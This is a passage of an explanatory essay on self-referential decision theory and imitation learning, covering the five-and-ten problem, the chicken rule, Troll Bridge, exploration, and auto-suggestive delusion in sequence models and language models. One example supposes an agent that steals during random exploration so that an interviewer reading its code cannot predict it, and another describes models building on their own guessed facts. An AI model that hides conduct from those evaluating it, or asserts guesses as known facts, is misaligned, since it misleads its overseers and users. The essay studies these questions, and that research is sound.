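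In the 2013 technical note *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein traces the problem to a design by Vladimir Slepnev, in which the agent tries to prove what each of its acts would yield and takes the best. An agent that only wants "enough" avoids the problem. Suppose it needs at least $7 and acts only on a proof that its act will bring that much. If it took the $5 because of such a proof, the proof's conclusion would be false, which can't happen in a sound system. But someone has to choose the target well, since an agent that needs only $4 might take either bill. Agents that compare options have to reason about acts they won't perform, and they can accept a false statement about one of those acts as true.

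### Knowing what one will do

The eight steps don't require the agent to believe that it chooses well. Step 2 uses only the agent's program, so the argument would still be valid if the agent had a terrible record. The professor's inference, by contrast, requires him to believe that he chooses well, but not to know what he will choose.

The professor and the agent both go wrong by evaluating an act with evidential supposition while keeping a belief about themselves. The professor adds "I slash my tyres" to his belief that he is sensible, and concludes that he has a good reason to slash them. The agent adds "I take the $10" to a proof that it takes the $5, and gets a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the value the agent then assigns to taking the $10 doesn't depend on what the bill is worth.

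The professor's mistake is easier to correct than the agent's. If he acts on it, he will see that he has four flat tyres and no appointment to miss. The agent acts on its mistake by not taking the $10, so it never sees what the $10 would have brought. Thinking for longer only leads it back to the same proof.

People have no trouble taking the $10 over the $5. In a comment on *Decision theory*, Demski suggests that someone who knows she will take the $10 may have absurd ideas about what would happen otherwise, such as that she would have to be blind to take the $5. These ideas do no harm because they concern the option she is right to reject, but a formal agent can have equally absurd ideas about the option it should take. Demski and Garrabrant don't expect real machines to fail in exactly this way. They use the example to show that nobody has a good general account of how an agent that can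 reason about itself should work out what its actions would lead to.

### Why uncertainty does not help

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent can be only 95% sure that it is in a five-and-ten problem and still make the usual mistake of expecting nothing from the $10 in that case. This is their reply to the objection that no real agent is certain what it will do. Suppose that in the other 5% of cases the agent correctly expects both bills to be worth their face value. It then values the $10 at 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = $0.50, and the $5 at $5. It will keep taking the $5 unless its confidence that it is in a five-and-ten problem drops below 50%.

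An agent might also know its code perfectly but not trust its hardware. This distrust avoids the prospector's division by zero, but the value of an unlikely act then depends on what would cause it, as with his accidental digs. In Demski and Garrabrant's version of the cosmic-ray example, an agent would go right instead of left only if a ray had damaged its circuits.

Suppose the left path is worth 5, the right path is worth 10, and having damaged circuits is worth −100. The agent expects that if it goes right, its circuits are damaged and its total is −90, so it goes left. But an undamaged agent that went right would get 10. If the agent goes left only because of this expectation of damage, it has made a mistake.

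A commenter on *Decision theory* suggests that the agent should choose a nonzero probability of taking each bill. The commenter uses an infinitely small probability, but the idea also works with 1%. An agent that believed the $10 bill would pay nothing would take the $5 bill 99% of the time and expect $4.95 on average, but it would actually average $5.05. Its belief would therefore be false, and a sound proof system couldn't prove it.

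Garrabrant answered that this agent is more than uncertain about its choice, because it does sometimes take the $10. He also thought the method relied on a neat separation between the agent and everything else. Suppose the agent has a twin with the same code and the same two bills, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores proofs about its own choice, it may be able to prove that its twin takes the $5, and therefore that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. The commenter replied that if each twin randomises separately, neither can prove what the other will do.

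### Trying everything now and then

Demski and Garrabrant discuss a deliberate version of this remedy called *epsilon-exploration*. The agent takes each option with some small probability, epsilon, whatever it thinks of that option. An agent that takes the $10 in 1% of rounds will do so about ten times in 1,000 rounds and see that the bill pays $10 each time. The agent mustn't be able to tell when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones.

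Exploration separates the act from the agent's usual reasons for it, roughly as the coin toss did for the hospital. One drawback is that exploration can include acts that can't be undone. An agent with a one in 1,000 chance each day of pressing a button that destroys the world has about a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 days.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard in a world where everyone explores occasionally. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it. If the agent steals only as a random experiment, the interviewer can't predict the theft and may not think a one-off is worth punishing. The agent may then conclude that stealing is to its advantage. But if it made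 stealing its normal policy, the interviewer would notice and reject it.

The agent learned from the random thefts what happens when it steals and nothing in its character led it to, but the interviewer cares about its character. The professor was wrong to let an act's usual causes affect its value, because nobody was going to respond to those causes. But an agent whose mind other people can read sometimes has to take such causes into account.

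### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev proposed the *chicken rule*, also called "playing chicken with the universe", for agents that decide by proving theorems. If such an agent ever proves that it won't take an option, it immediately takes that option.

Suppose an agent with this rule could prove that it gets $0 if it takes the $10. It can also prove from the code for U that it gets $10 if it takes the $10. It can't get both amounts, so it has proved that it won't take the $10, and the rule makes it take the $10. It then gets $10, so it proved something false. If its proof system is sound, this can't happen, so the spurious proof doesn't exist. The agent finds the correct values of both choices and takes the $10.

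Levi wanted to forbid a deliberating agent from having any credence about its present choice. The chicken rule is weaker, since it only ensures that a consistent agent can't prove what it will choose until it has chosen. It also doesn't require the agent to ignore anything. The agent may look for a proof of what it will do, but it won't find one, because if it found one it would do the opposite.

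*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that contradictions can return through facts correlated with a choice. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose, and someone proves from a scan of its brain that it will picture a 5, without first proving that it will take the $5. They can also prove that if it takes the $10, it will first picture a 10. Assuming that it takes the $10 therefore implies that it pictures both numbers, although it only ever pictures one. The same problem can arise with a perfect predictor in place of the mental picture.

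An agent that drew every conclusion available to it would be safe from this. If taking the $10 leads to a contradiction, that proves the agent won't take the $10, so the chicken rule applies. The objection works against agents that draw only some of those conclusions. Garrabrant makes a similar point about an agent with an erratic theorem prover, which might fail to prove "I take the $5" but prove "I take the $5, and 1 + 1 = 2". The agent could then build a spurious proof from the longer sentence without triggering the rule. Any real program has limited time, so this weakness is hard to avoid.

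### Troll Bridge

The professor assumed that he usually chooses well, but an agent that works by proof can't establish the corresponding premise about its own logic. Readers work through the reason in the LessWrong discussion of Patrick LaVictoire's *An Introduction to Löb's Theorem in MIRI Research*. The statement "2 + 2 = 5 is not provable" is equivalent to "if 2 + 2 = 5 were provable, it would be true". By Löb's theorem, a system that could prove the second statement could also prove that 2 + 2 = 5. So a consistent system can't prove that it is consistent.

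For the same reason, an agent can't prove in general that everything its future self proves will be true, so it's hard for it to verify improvements to its own code. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI* list several partial answers to such problems, but none that is fully satisfactory as of 2026.

Demski's *Troll Bridge* presents a decision problem, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat, where an agent's doubt about its own logic leads it to be certain that crossing a bridge will end in disaster. The agent wants to cross, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason. Crossing safely is worth +10, staying off the bridge 0, and being on it when it explodes −10.

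In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent looks for proofs of what each act would yield and takes the one with the highest value it can prove. Its reasoning about crossing goes like this:

1. Suppose I can prove that crossing yields −10.
2. Suppose that I cross anyway. I cross only if I have proved a better value for crossing, such as +10.
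3. Since I do cross, and my logic can verify this by running my program, it proves that I get both −10 and the better value.
4. So my logic is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
5. So if I can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10.
6. By Löb's theorem, I can prove that crossing yields −10.

The agent can also prove that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it stays off. An agent that acts only on proof could hardly do anything else, because it can't prove its logic is consistent and so can't prove the bridge is safe. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it ought to be unsure. The agent also reasons as if crossing a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

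The agent imagines a sensible act and infers that its reasoning must be unsound, which is the reverse of the professor's error of imagining a foolish act and inferring that he must have had a good reason for it. The smoking lesion has the same structure as Troll Bridge, because in both a hidden fault would cause the act and also make it turn out badly.

In Demski's probabilistic version, the agent has no good reason to stay off the bridge. It has degrees of belief and can take risks, though it assigns probability zero to anything it can disprove. Under its chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected value, and it stays off the bridge if the two are tied. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

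Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10. The expected value of crossing is then below 0, so the agent would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, then crossing does yield −10. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing yields −10, and it becomes certain that the bridge will blow up if it crosses.

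The agent would refuse to cross however small the loss from an explosion. If the loss were 0.000001 and a safe crossing were worth 10, an agent that weighed the risk in the ordinary way would cross if it saw more than about one chance in ten million that the bridge would hold. This agent sees no chance of a safe crossing, even though it may be nearly certain that its logic is consistent.

One reader objected that the argument depends on details of the agent's code, such as what it does when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that one can change the troll to match the agent. If the agent crosses when the two values are tied, for example, the troll can treat a tie as another dumb reason.

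Experience doesn't necessarily help either. In a version with exploration, the troll also punishes crossings that the agent makes at random. *Logical induction* is a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical claims and improving them over time. Demski argues that an agent using it might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards and doesn't reason about proofs, has a milder problem. It can keep crossing if it starts out expecting a good result, but if it starts out pessimistic, the troll's punishment of exploration may stop it from learning to cross.

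The chicken rule therefore exposes the agent to one kind of spurious proof, but it blocks the five-and-ten kind, which is much more common.

### Is the agent's reasoning sane?

A commenter on *Troll Bridge* thought the argument sounded reasonable in plain English. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do. So the bridge blows up, and the agent should not cross. Demski agreed that the argument isn't obviously crazy, but he didn't think it was obviously sane either.

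He compared it to a chess player who sees that she can move her queen into danger and force checkmate in four moves. She then reasons that only poor players put their queens in danger, and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves. She concludes that she would bungle them too if she made the move, so she decides against it. Demski objects that she can't tell whether the move is foolish until she has worked out what it leads to, and she can't do that properly if she starts by assuming that only a fool would make it.

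The commenter replied that a player's form can vary from day to day, so someone who has just made several bad moves has reason to avoid plans that need precise play. Demski conceded this, and also that a move that looks foolish on other grounds can be evidence that the player's next moves will be foolish. He still rejected circular reasoning in which the move looks foolish only because bad moves will follow it, and bad moves will follow it only because it is foolish.

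It seems right that the player can judge her form from the moves she has already made and use that judgement for every option, but shouldn't lower it for one option just because she imagines taking it. The probabilistic agent at the bridge breaks this rule, since it has no separate evidence that its logic is faulty. Demski thinks the agent that acts only on proof may be closer to the sane case, because it has an independent reason to stay off any bridge it can't prove safe.

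Another commenter pointed out that the agent's conclusion would be correct for an observer. Someone who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge could infer that its logic was inconsistent, and should expect an explosion. The prospector's daughter likewise had good reason to expect gold where her father was digging. The agent and the prospector are both using an observer's inference to decide what to do.

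### Giving counterfactuals more freedom

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski suggests that people have been looking too hard for a correct way to work out what would happen if an agent acted differently. He compares the problem to probability theory, which requires only that a person's probabilities be consistent. Someone who gives rain a 30% chance must give no rain a 70% chance, but the theory doesn't specify how likely rain is. Similarly, a theory of counterfactuals could allow agents to hold many different beliefs about what their actions would lead to, and rule out only inconsistent ones.

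The most permissive version requires only that an agent's belief about the result of an act counts as false if the agent performs the act and the result doesn't occur. The agent can therefore test its beliefs about an act by performing it, but if it doesn't perform the act, a proof about the act need not change those beliefs.

This blocks the argument at the bridge. An agent that expects +10 from crossing can keep that expectation even if it can prove that crossing yields −10. It can then cross because crossing looks good, which isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. The agent therefore can't show that if crossing provably yields −10, then it does yield −10, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Without a proof of −10, the agent can expect +10 from crossing and get it.

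Making the agent respond less strongly to proofs would also block the argument. If the agent still doubted that the bridge would explode after finding a proof that it would, it might cross anyway, and again the proof wouldn't lead to an explosion. Demski finds this unprincipled, because paying more attention to proofs normally improves an agent's beliefs, but here it would make the agent's decisions worse.

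He also rejects the most permissive version of his idea. He argues that if an agent's expectations about what an act would bring about differ from its expectations given that it performs the act, someone can sell it a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that each look acceptable to it but together guarantee a loss. He therefore wants the two expectations to agree in real situations and allows them to differ only in hypothetical ones, such as the imagined discovery of a proof that crossing is disastrous. He says he hasn't yet constructed a theory that does this.

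Demski's approach could remove the unfounded doubt of the agent at the bridge, but the prospector would still need the tickle defence against his unfounded confidence. On a morning when he has smelled nothing, his figure for b given that he digs there may still be 13.57. If his estimate of what digging there would bring has to agree with that figure, he will go to b.

### Evaluating an altered copy

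The writer who invented the professor proposed a fix for both kinds of error. To evaluate an act, the agent imagines a copy of itself altered to perform that act and works out what would happen to the copy. In every other situation, the copy behaves as the original would.

For this to work, U has to take an agent as its input and pay out whatever that agent takes. Write A₅ for the copy that always takes the $5, and A₁₀ for the copy that always takes the $10. The agent now looks for a proof of a sentence of the form

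"U(A₅) = x, and U(A₁₀) = y".

As before, the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof with x > y, and otherwise takes the $10. U returns 5 for A₅, which takes the $5, and 10 for A₁₀, which takes the $10. These values follow from a few lines of code, and if the agent's logic is consistent, it can't prove any others, so it finds no proof with x > y and takes the $10.

Löb's theorem no longer leads the agent to take the $5. If the agent could prove that U(A₁₀) = 0, it would still take the $5. But the sentence is about the copy, which would still take the $10 and get $10. The agent's choice doesn't make the sentence true, so the agent can't show that the sentence would be true if it were provable.

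The professor's reasoning fails in the same way. He should imagine a copy of himself that someone has altered to slash the tyres. The copy ends up with four flat tyres and has to walk a long way home. He can't infer that it had a good reason to slash them, because the alteration already explains why it did.

The method also gives a sensible result in the logical version of Troll Bridge. A copy that someone has altered to cross gets +10 unless the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can't prove that its logic is consistent, so it can't prove that the copy is safe. Unless its logic is unsound, it can't prove that the bridge explodes either. An agent that acts only on proof therefore stays off the bridge without being certain that it would explode, while an agent that can weigh risks can cross.

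Altering just one decision is useful when an agent has several to make. In another of the writer's examples, an agent names a prize and then has to choose the same prize again to receive it. A copy altered to name $10 still makes its second choice in the usual way. It sees that asking for $5 would now get it nothing, so it asks for $10. The writer expected the method to work with almost any way of searching for proofs, but had not tested it in a theorem prover.

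A commenter replied that the repair works for the five-and-ten problem but is basically CDT, because altering the copy is a form of do(a). It might therefore fail on harder problems that proof-based agents were meant to solve, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver can't tell whether he has already passed an exit. The writer answered that the repair was only meant to let agents that prove things about themselves make very simple decisions, and that one could build other decision theories on the same method.

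The comparison with CDT isn't exact when something else in the world reads the agent's code. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its prediction by running whatever program U receives. It then puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if U receives a copy that always takes one box, and leaves the box empty if the copy always takes both. The agent therefore takes one box, whereas a CDT agent would treat the prediction as already fixed and take both. This result depends on the programmer letting the predictor see the altered copy rather than only the original.

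Letting others see the copy can also lower the agent's payoff, as the writer acknowledges. Suppose the agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that reads its code and cooperates only if this makes the agent cooperate. A copy altered to cooperate would do so whatever the opponent did, so the opponent defects and the copy gets 0. The opponent also defects against a copy that always defects, which gets 1. The agent therefore defects and gets 1, although it could have got 2 by making its cooperation depend on the opponent's. It can't learn this from the copies, because each copy's choice is fixed.

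## Models trained to imitate experts

Suppose someone trains a *sequence model* on the prospector's logbook from the years when his nose worked. Each entry records where he dug and what he found, but not what he smelled. A sequence model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next item is, given the items so far. Language models are sequence models whose items are pieces of text. After 1,000 entries, the model correctly predicts that he digs at b on 14% of days and finds gold on 67.9% of those days.

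The prospector's daughter could safely use these predictions while her father does the digging. But suppose she connects the program to a digging machine, which picks sites at random in the proportions the program predicts. Whenever the machine goes to b, the program still predicts gold with probability 67.9%. The machine can't smell anything, so it finds gold there only 10% of the time.

In an *auto-suggestive delusion*, a model treats its own action as evidence of something only the expert knew. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) analysed this error in *Shaking the foundations*, building on work Ortega and D. A. Braun published in 2010.

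### The prize and the frog

Their main example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. Each is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and the record shows only which box the expert opened and what was inside. Every entry therefore reads "box 1, prize" or "box 2, prize". A model trained on this record gives each box a probability of 1/2. Once it sees which box the expert opened, it predicts the prize with certainty, and it is always right.

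Now the model has to open a box itself. It follows its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a fair coin, and picks box 1. If it conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

P(prize in 1 | opens 1) = (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1.

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is there, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 if the prize is in box 2. The same calculation works for box 2, so whichever box the model picks, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being there.

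Under an intervention, the model picks box 1 with the same probability, q, wherever the prize is, so q cancels:

P(prize in 1 | do(opens 1)) = (q × 1/2) / (q × 1/2 + q × 1/2) = 1/2.

The correct probability of finding the prize is therefore 1/2. If the expert opened the right box only 80% of the time, conditioning would give 80%, but the correct answer would still be 1/2. A better expert makes the error larger, just as a better nose did for the prospector. If the model could see where the prize was, both calculations would give the same answer.

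### Learning only from effects

Ortega and colleagues recommend that a model treat its own actions as interventions and learn only from their effects. If it opens box 1 and finds a frog, it should conclude that the prize is in box 2, but it should conclude nothing from having picked box 1. Write θ for the hidden fact, a for the model's action and o for what it then observes. The two ways of updating are

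P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have done a if θ were true.

They compared the two formulas in a simulated game with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The imitator knows all these figures but not which arm is best. The table shows how one pull changes the imitator's odds that the arm it pulled, rather than any one of the others, is the best.

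| Result of the pull | Conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Pays out | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| Pays nothing | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

An imitator that conditions on its own pulls becomes more confident in an arm with each pull, even when the arm gives no reward. It treats each pull as new evidence from the expert, much as the baker treated each of her ticks as a success she had observed. The expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best as it would be otherwise, so the evidence from the pull outweighs the missing reward.

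Each method had three runs of 20 rounds. With conditioning, the imitator settled on the best arm in one run but never pulled it in the last ten rounds of the other two. In one of those two, it pulled the same poor arm in 19 of the 20 rounds. With intervention, it pulled the best arm eight or nine times in the last ten rounds of all three runs. Three runs can only illustrate the theory, and the simulation used known probabilities rather than a trained network.

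The remedy also requires knowing what causes what. Suppose a conjuror waits to see which box a player chooses and then slips the prize into it. The record would again contain only "box 1, prize" and "box 2, prize", but now the model would be right to expect the prize in whichever box it opened. Because the two games produce identical records, no number of records could show which calculation to use. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a test, based on a diagram of the assumed causes, for whether imitation is feasible when the expert and the learner receive different information. When the test fails, imitation may still be possible, but it requires quantitative knowledge of how the expert behaved.

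According to *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022), the error is large when most of the evidence about the hidden fact comes from the expert's choices, for example when the expert always acts the same way in a given situation but the results are noisy. The error is small when the results soon reveal the hidden fact.

### Teaching a model while it acts

Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to train a model so that it treats its own actions correctly. In the game with the boxes, each round of training would go like this:

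1. The trainer hides the prize at random and tells the expert, but not the model, where it is.
2. The model gives a probability for each box the expert might open, then picks its own box using those probabilities.
3. The expert reveals the box they would have opened. The lower the probability the model gave that box, the larger its penalty.
4. The trainer discards the expert's answer and opens the box the model picked.
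5. The model predicts what is inside, and its penalty depends in the same way on what is really there.

Step 3 is *counterfactual teaching*, because the penalty depends on what the expert would have done. Step 5 is *factual teaching*. Half of the boxes the model picks contain frogs, so it learns to give the prize a probability of 1/2. In longer games, its history contains its own actions, which it chose without knowing the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model trained this way learns to treat those past actions as interventions.

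The drawback is that the expert must be available to respond to situations the model has created. With only recordings, the trainer can't continue once the model opens box 1 in a game where the expert opened box 2, since the recording doesn't show what would have followed. Switching to a recording that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was in box 1. In 2021 this was an open problem, and Ortega and colleagues argued that more recordings wouldn't solve it without assumptions about the hidden fact.

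*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) describes a resulting habit called *latching*. A learner trained as if the expert had produced its whole history may pick its first action at random and then keep repeating it. The learner can't ignore its history, because it needs it to work out the hidden fact. Training on histories the learner itself produced avoids this false assumption. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) covers more cases, including those where the hidden fact changes while the expert is acting.

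### The stock trader and the padlock

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) showed that a model can lose the delusion without an expert's help. In the paper's example, a trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, perhaps from intuition or private data. She buys before every rise and sells before every fall, so she always makes a profit. A model is trained on a record of her trades and profits, which leaves out what she knew. When the model trades for itself, it buys or sells at random but predicts a profit each time. If rises and falls are equally likely, it loses money on half its trades.

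The trainer can correct this by continuing to train the model on its own trades and their real results. The model picks these trades without knowing which way the stock will move, so in the new record buying is followed by a loss as often as by a profit. The trainer doesn't need to know the hidden fact, but must let it vary anew each time, have the model act, and record what happens. The prospector's daughter could do this by letting the machine dig for another 1,000 days. It would go to b on about 140 of them and find gold on about 14, and from those days the program would learn that the chance of finding gold there is 10%.

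Douglas and colleagues tested this by training a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on records of experts opening a simulated padlock. The padlock opens when 15 switches match a secret code. The first ten digits were the same in every game, but the last five changed at random. The experts always knew the whole code, while the model could learn only the first ten digits. In the records, the lock always opened once an expert had finished flipping switches, so the model predicted that the lock would also open after its own flips.

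The delusion score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted chance of success and the true chance. It is zero when the two match. After training on the experts, the model scored 1.3863, about the same as a model that was certain of success when the true chance was one in four. Further training on its own games, with failures labelled as failures, reduced the score by 87%, to 0.1773.

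Further training made the model's predictions much more realistic but barely increased how often it opened the lock, from 16.3% to 17.1% of games, because it had no way to determine the last five digits. The experts' records were still useful, since a model trained only on random play opened the lock in 0.05% of games.

Douglas and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which a model plays as if its own later moves would be bad. In a game with three rounds, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each time. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after starting with a diamond. A model trained on their games and told to play like a winner therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. But if it started with a diamond, it would play two more and win. It makes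 the same kind of mistake as the chess player who rejected a strong move because she expected to bungle the next four.

To test the remedy for this second error, they trained a model on every possible game of noughts and crosses, told it to play like a winner, and retrained it twice on its own games. Its average score against a random opponent rose from 0.71 to 0.83 when it went first, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5. But their measure of the error ended slightly higher than it started. Their proof that the error disappears assumes that the retraining continues indefinitely.

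### Do current models show the effect?

A language model could show the delusion when it guesses at a fact. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model guesses that "Maxwell" wrote a research paper. People who name an author in writing have usually checked, so the model may treat its guess as if it came from someone who knew, and build on it in later sentences. Training a later model on such text would reinforce the mistake.

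Both papers predate the current generation of models, and neither tested a full-scale language model. Douglas and colleagues suggested that the usual ways of turning a language model into an assistant already reduce the delusion, because these methods train the model further on its own output. No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested current models for the delusion itself, though two from 2025 report related effects.

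Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again with the first answer either visible or hidden. When Gemma 3 12B was given no new information, its confidence in its first answer was almost exactly right on average if the answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high if it was visible, and the model never changed a visible answer. When the researchers replaced its answer to an easy question with a wrong one, the model usually corrected the error, so it wasn't simply copying the answer it saw.

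The model gave its own answer extra weight, although that answer contained no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the researchers said that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. It therefore resembles the auto-suggestive delusion but works differently, since a model with that delusion goes wrong by treating its own output like someone else's. Kumaran and colleagues explain the effect as a drive for self-consistency. The model may also have learned from human writing that people tend to stand by their answers.

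Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running total over many turns and planted wrong totals among their earlier answers. The more errors the researchers planted, the more often the models got the next addition wrong, even when they only had to add correctly to the previous total. Larger models had the same problem. This result is closer to the three-card game than to the boxes, because the models continued the record as if a careless person were doing the sums.

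Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their developers had trained them with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts at a task, so the result fits the idea that training on its own attempts helps a model. But it may also be because these models don't see their reasoning from earlier turns, since Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns helped ordinary models too.

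### An error without self-belief

The professor's argument starts from his belief that he usually chooses well, but an imitator can be misled in the same way without any belief about itself. A written list of how often the prospector found gold at each site would give the same 67.9% for b. Lowering the imitator's confidence in its own competence therefore wouldn't help, because the expert's competence is what misleads it.

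The error also comes at a different stage. The professor overrates an act and may then do it, whereas the program overrates a site after the digging machine has picked it. But if the daughter tells the machine to go wherever the program predicts the highest takings, it will dig at b every day. It then acts as the prospector would if he trusted his conditional values, though it has nothing like his pride in his own skill.

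The imitator's error should be easier to correct than the prospector's in one respect. The prospector can't be sure that a faint scent didn't influence his choice, but the machine's builder can check that only the earlier items and a random number generator determined what the machine did. Ortega and colleagues suggest using different symbols for an item the model generated and the same item from outside. The model would still have to learn from its own actions what each symbol is evidence of, and it would have more to learn. For example, three items with two possible values each have 8 possible histories, but 64 if each item can come from either source.
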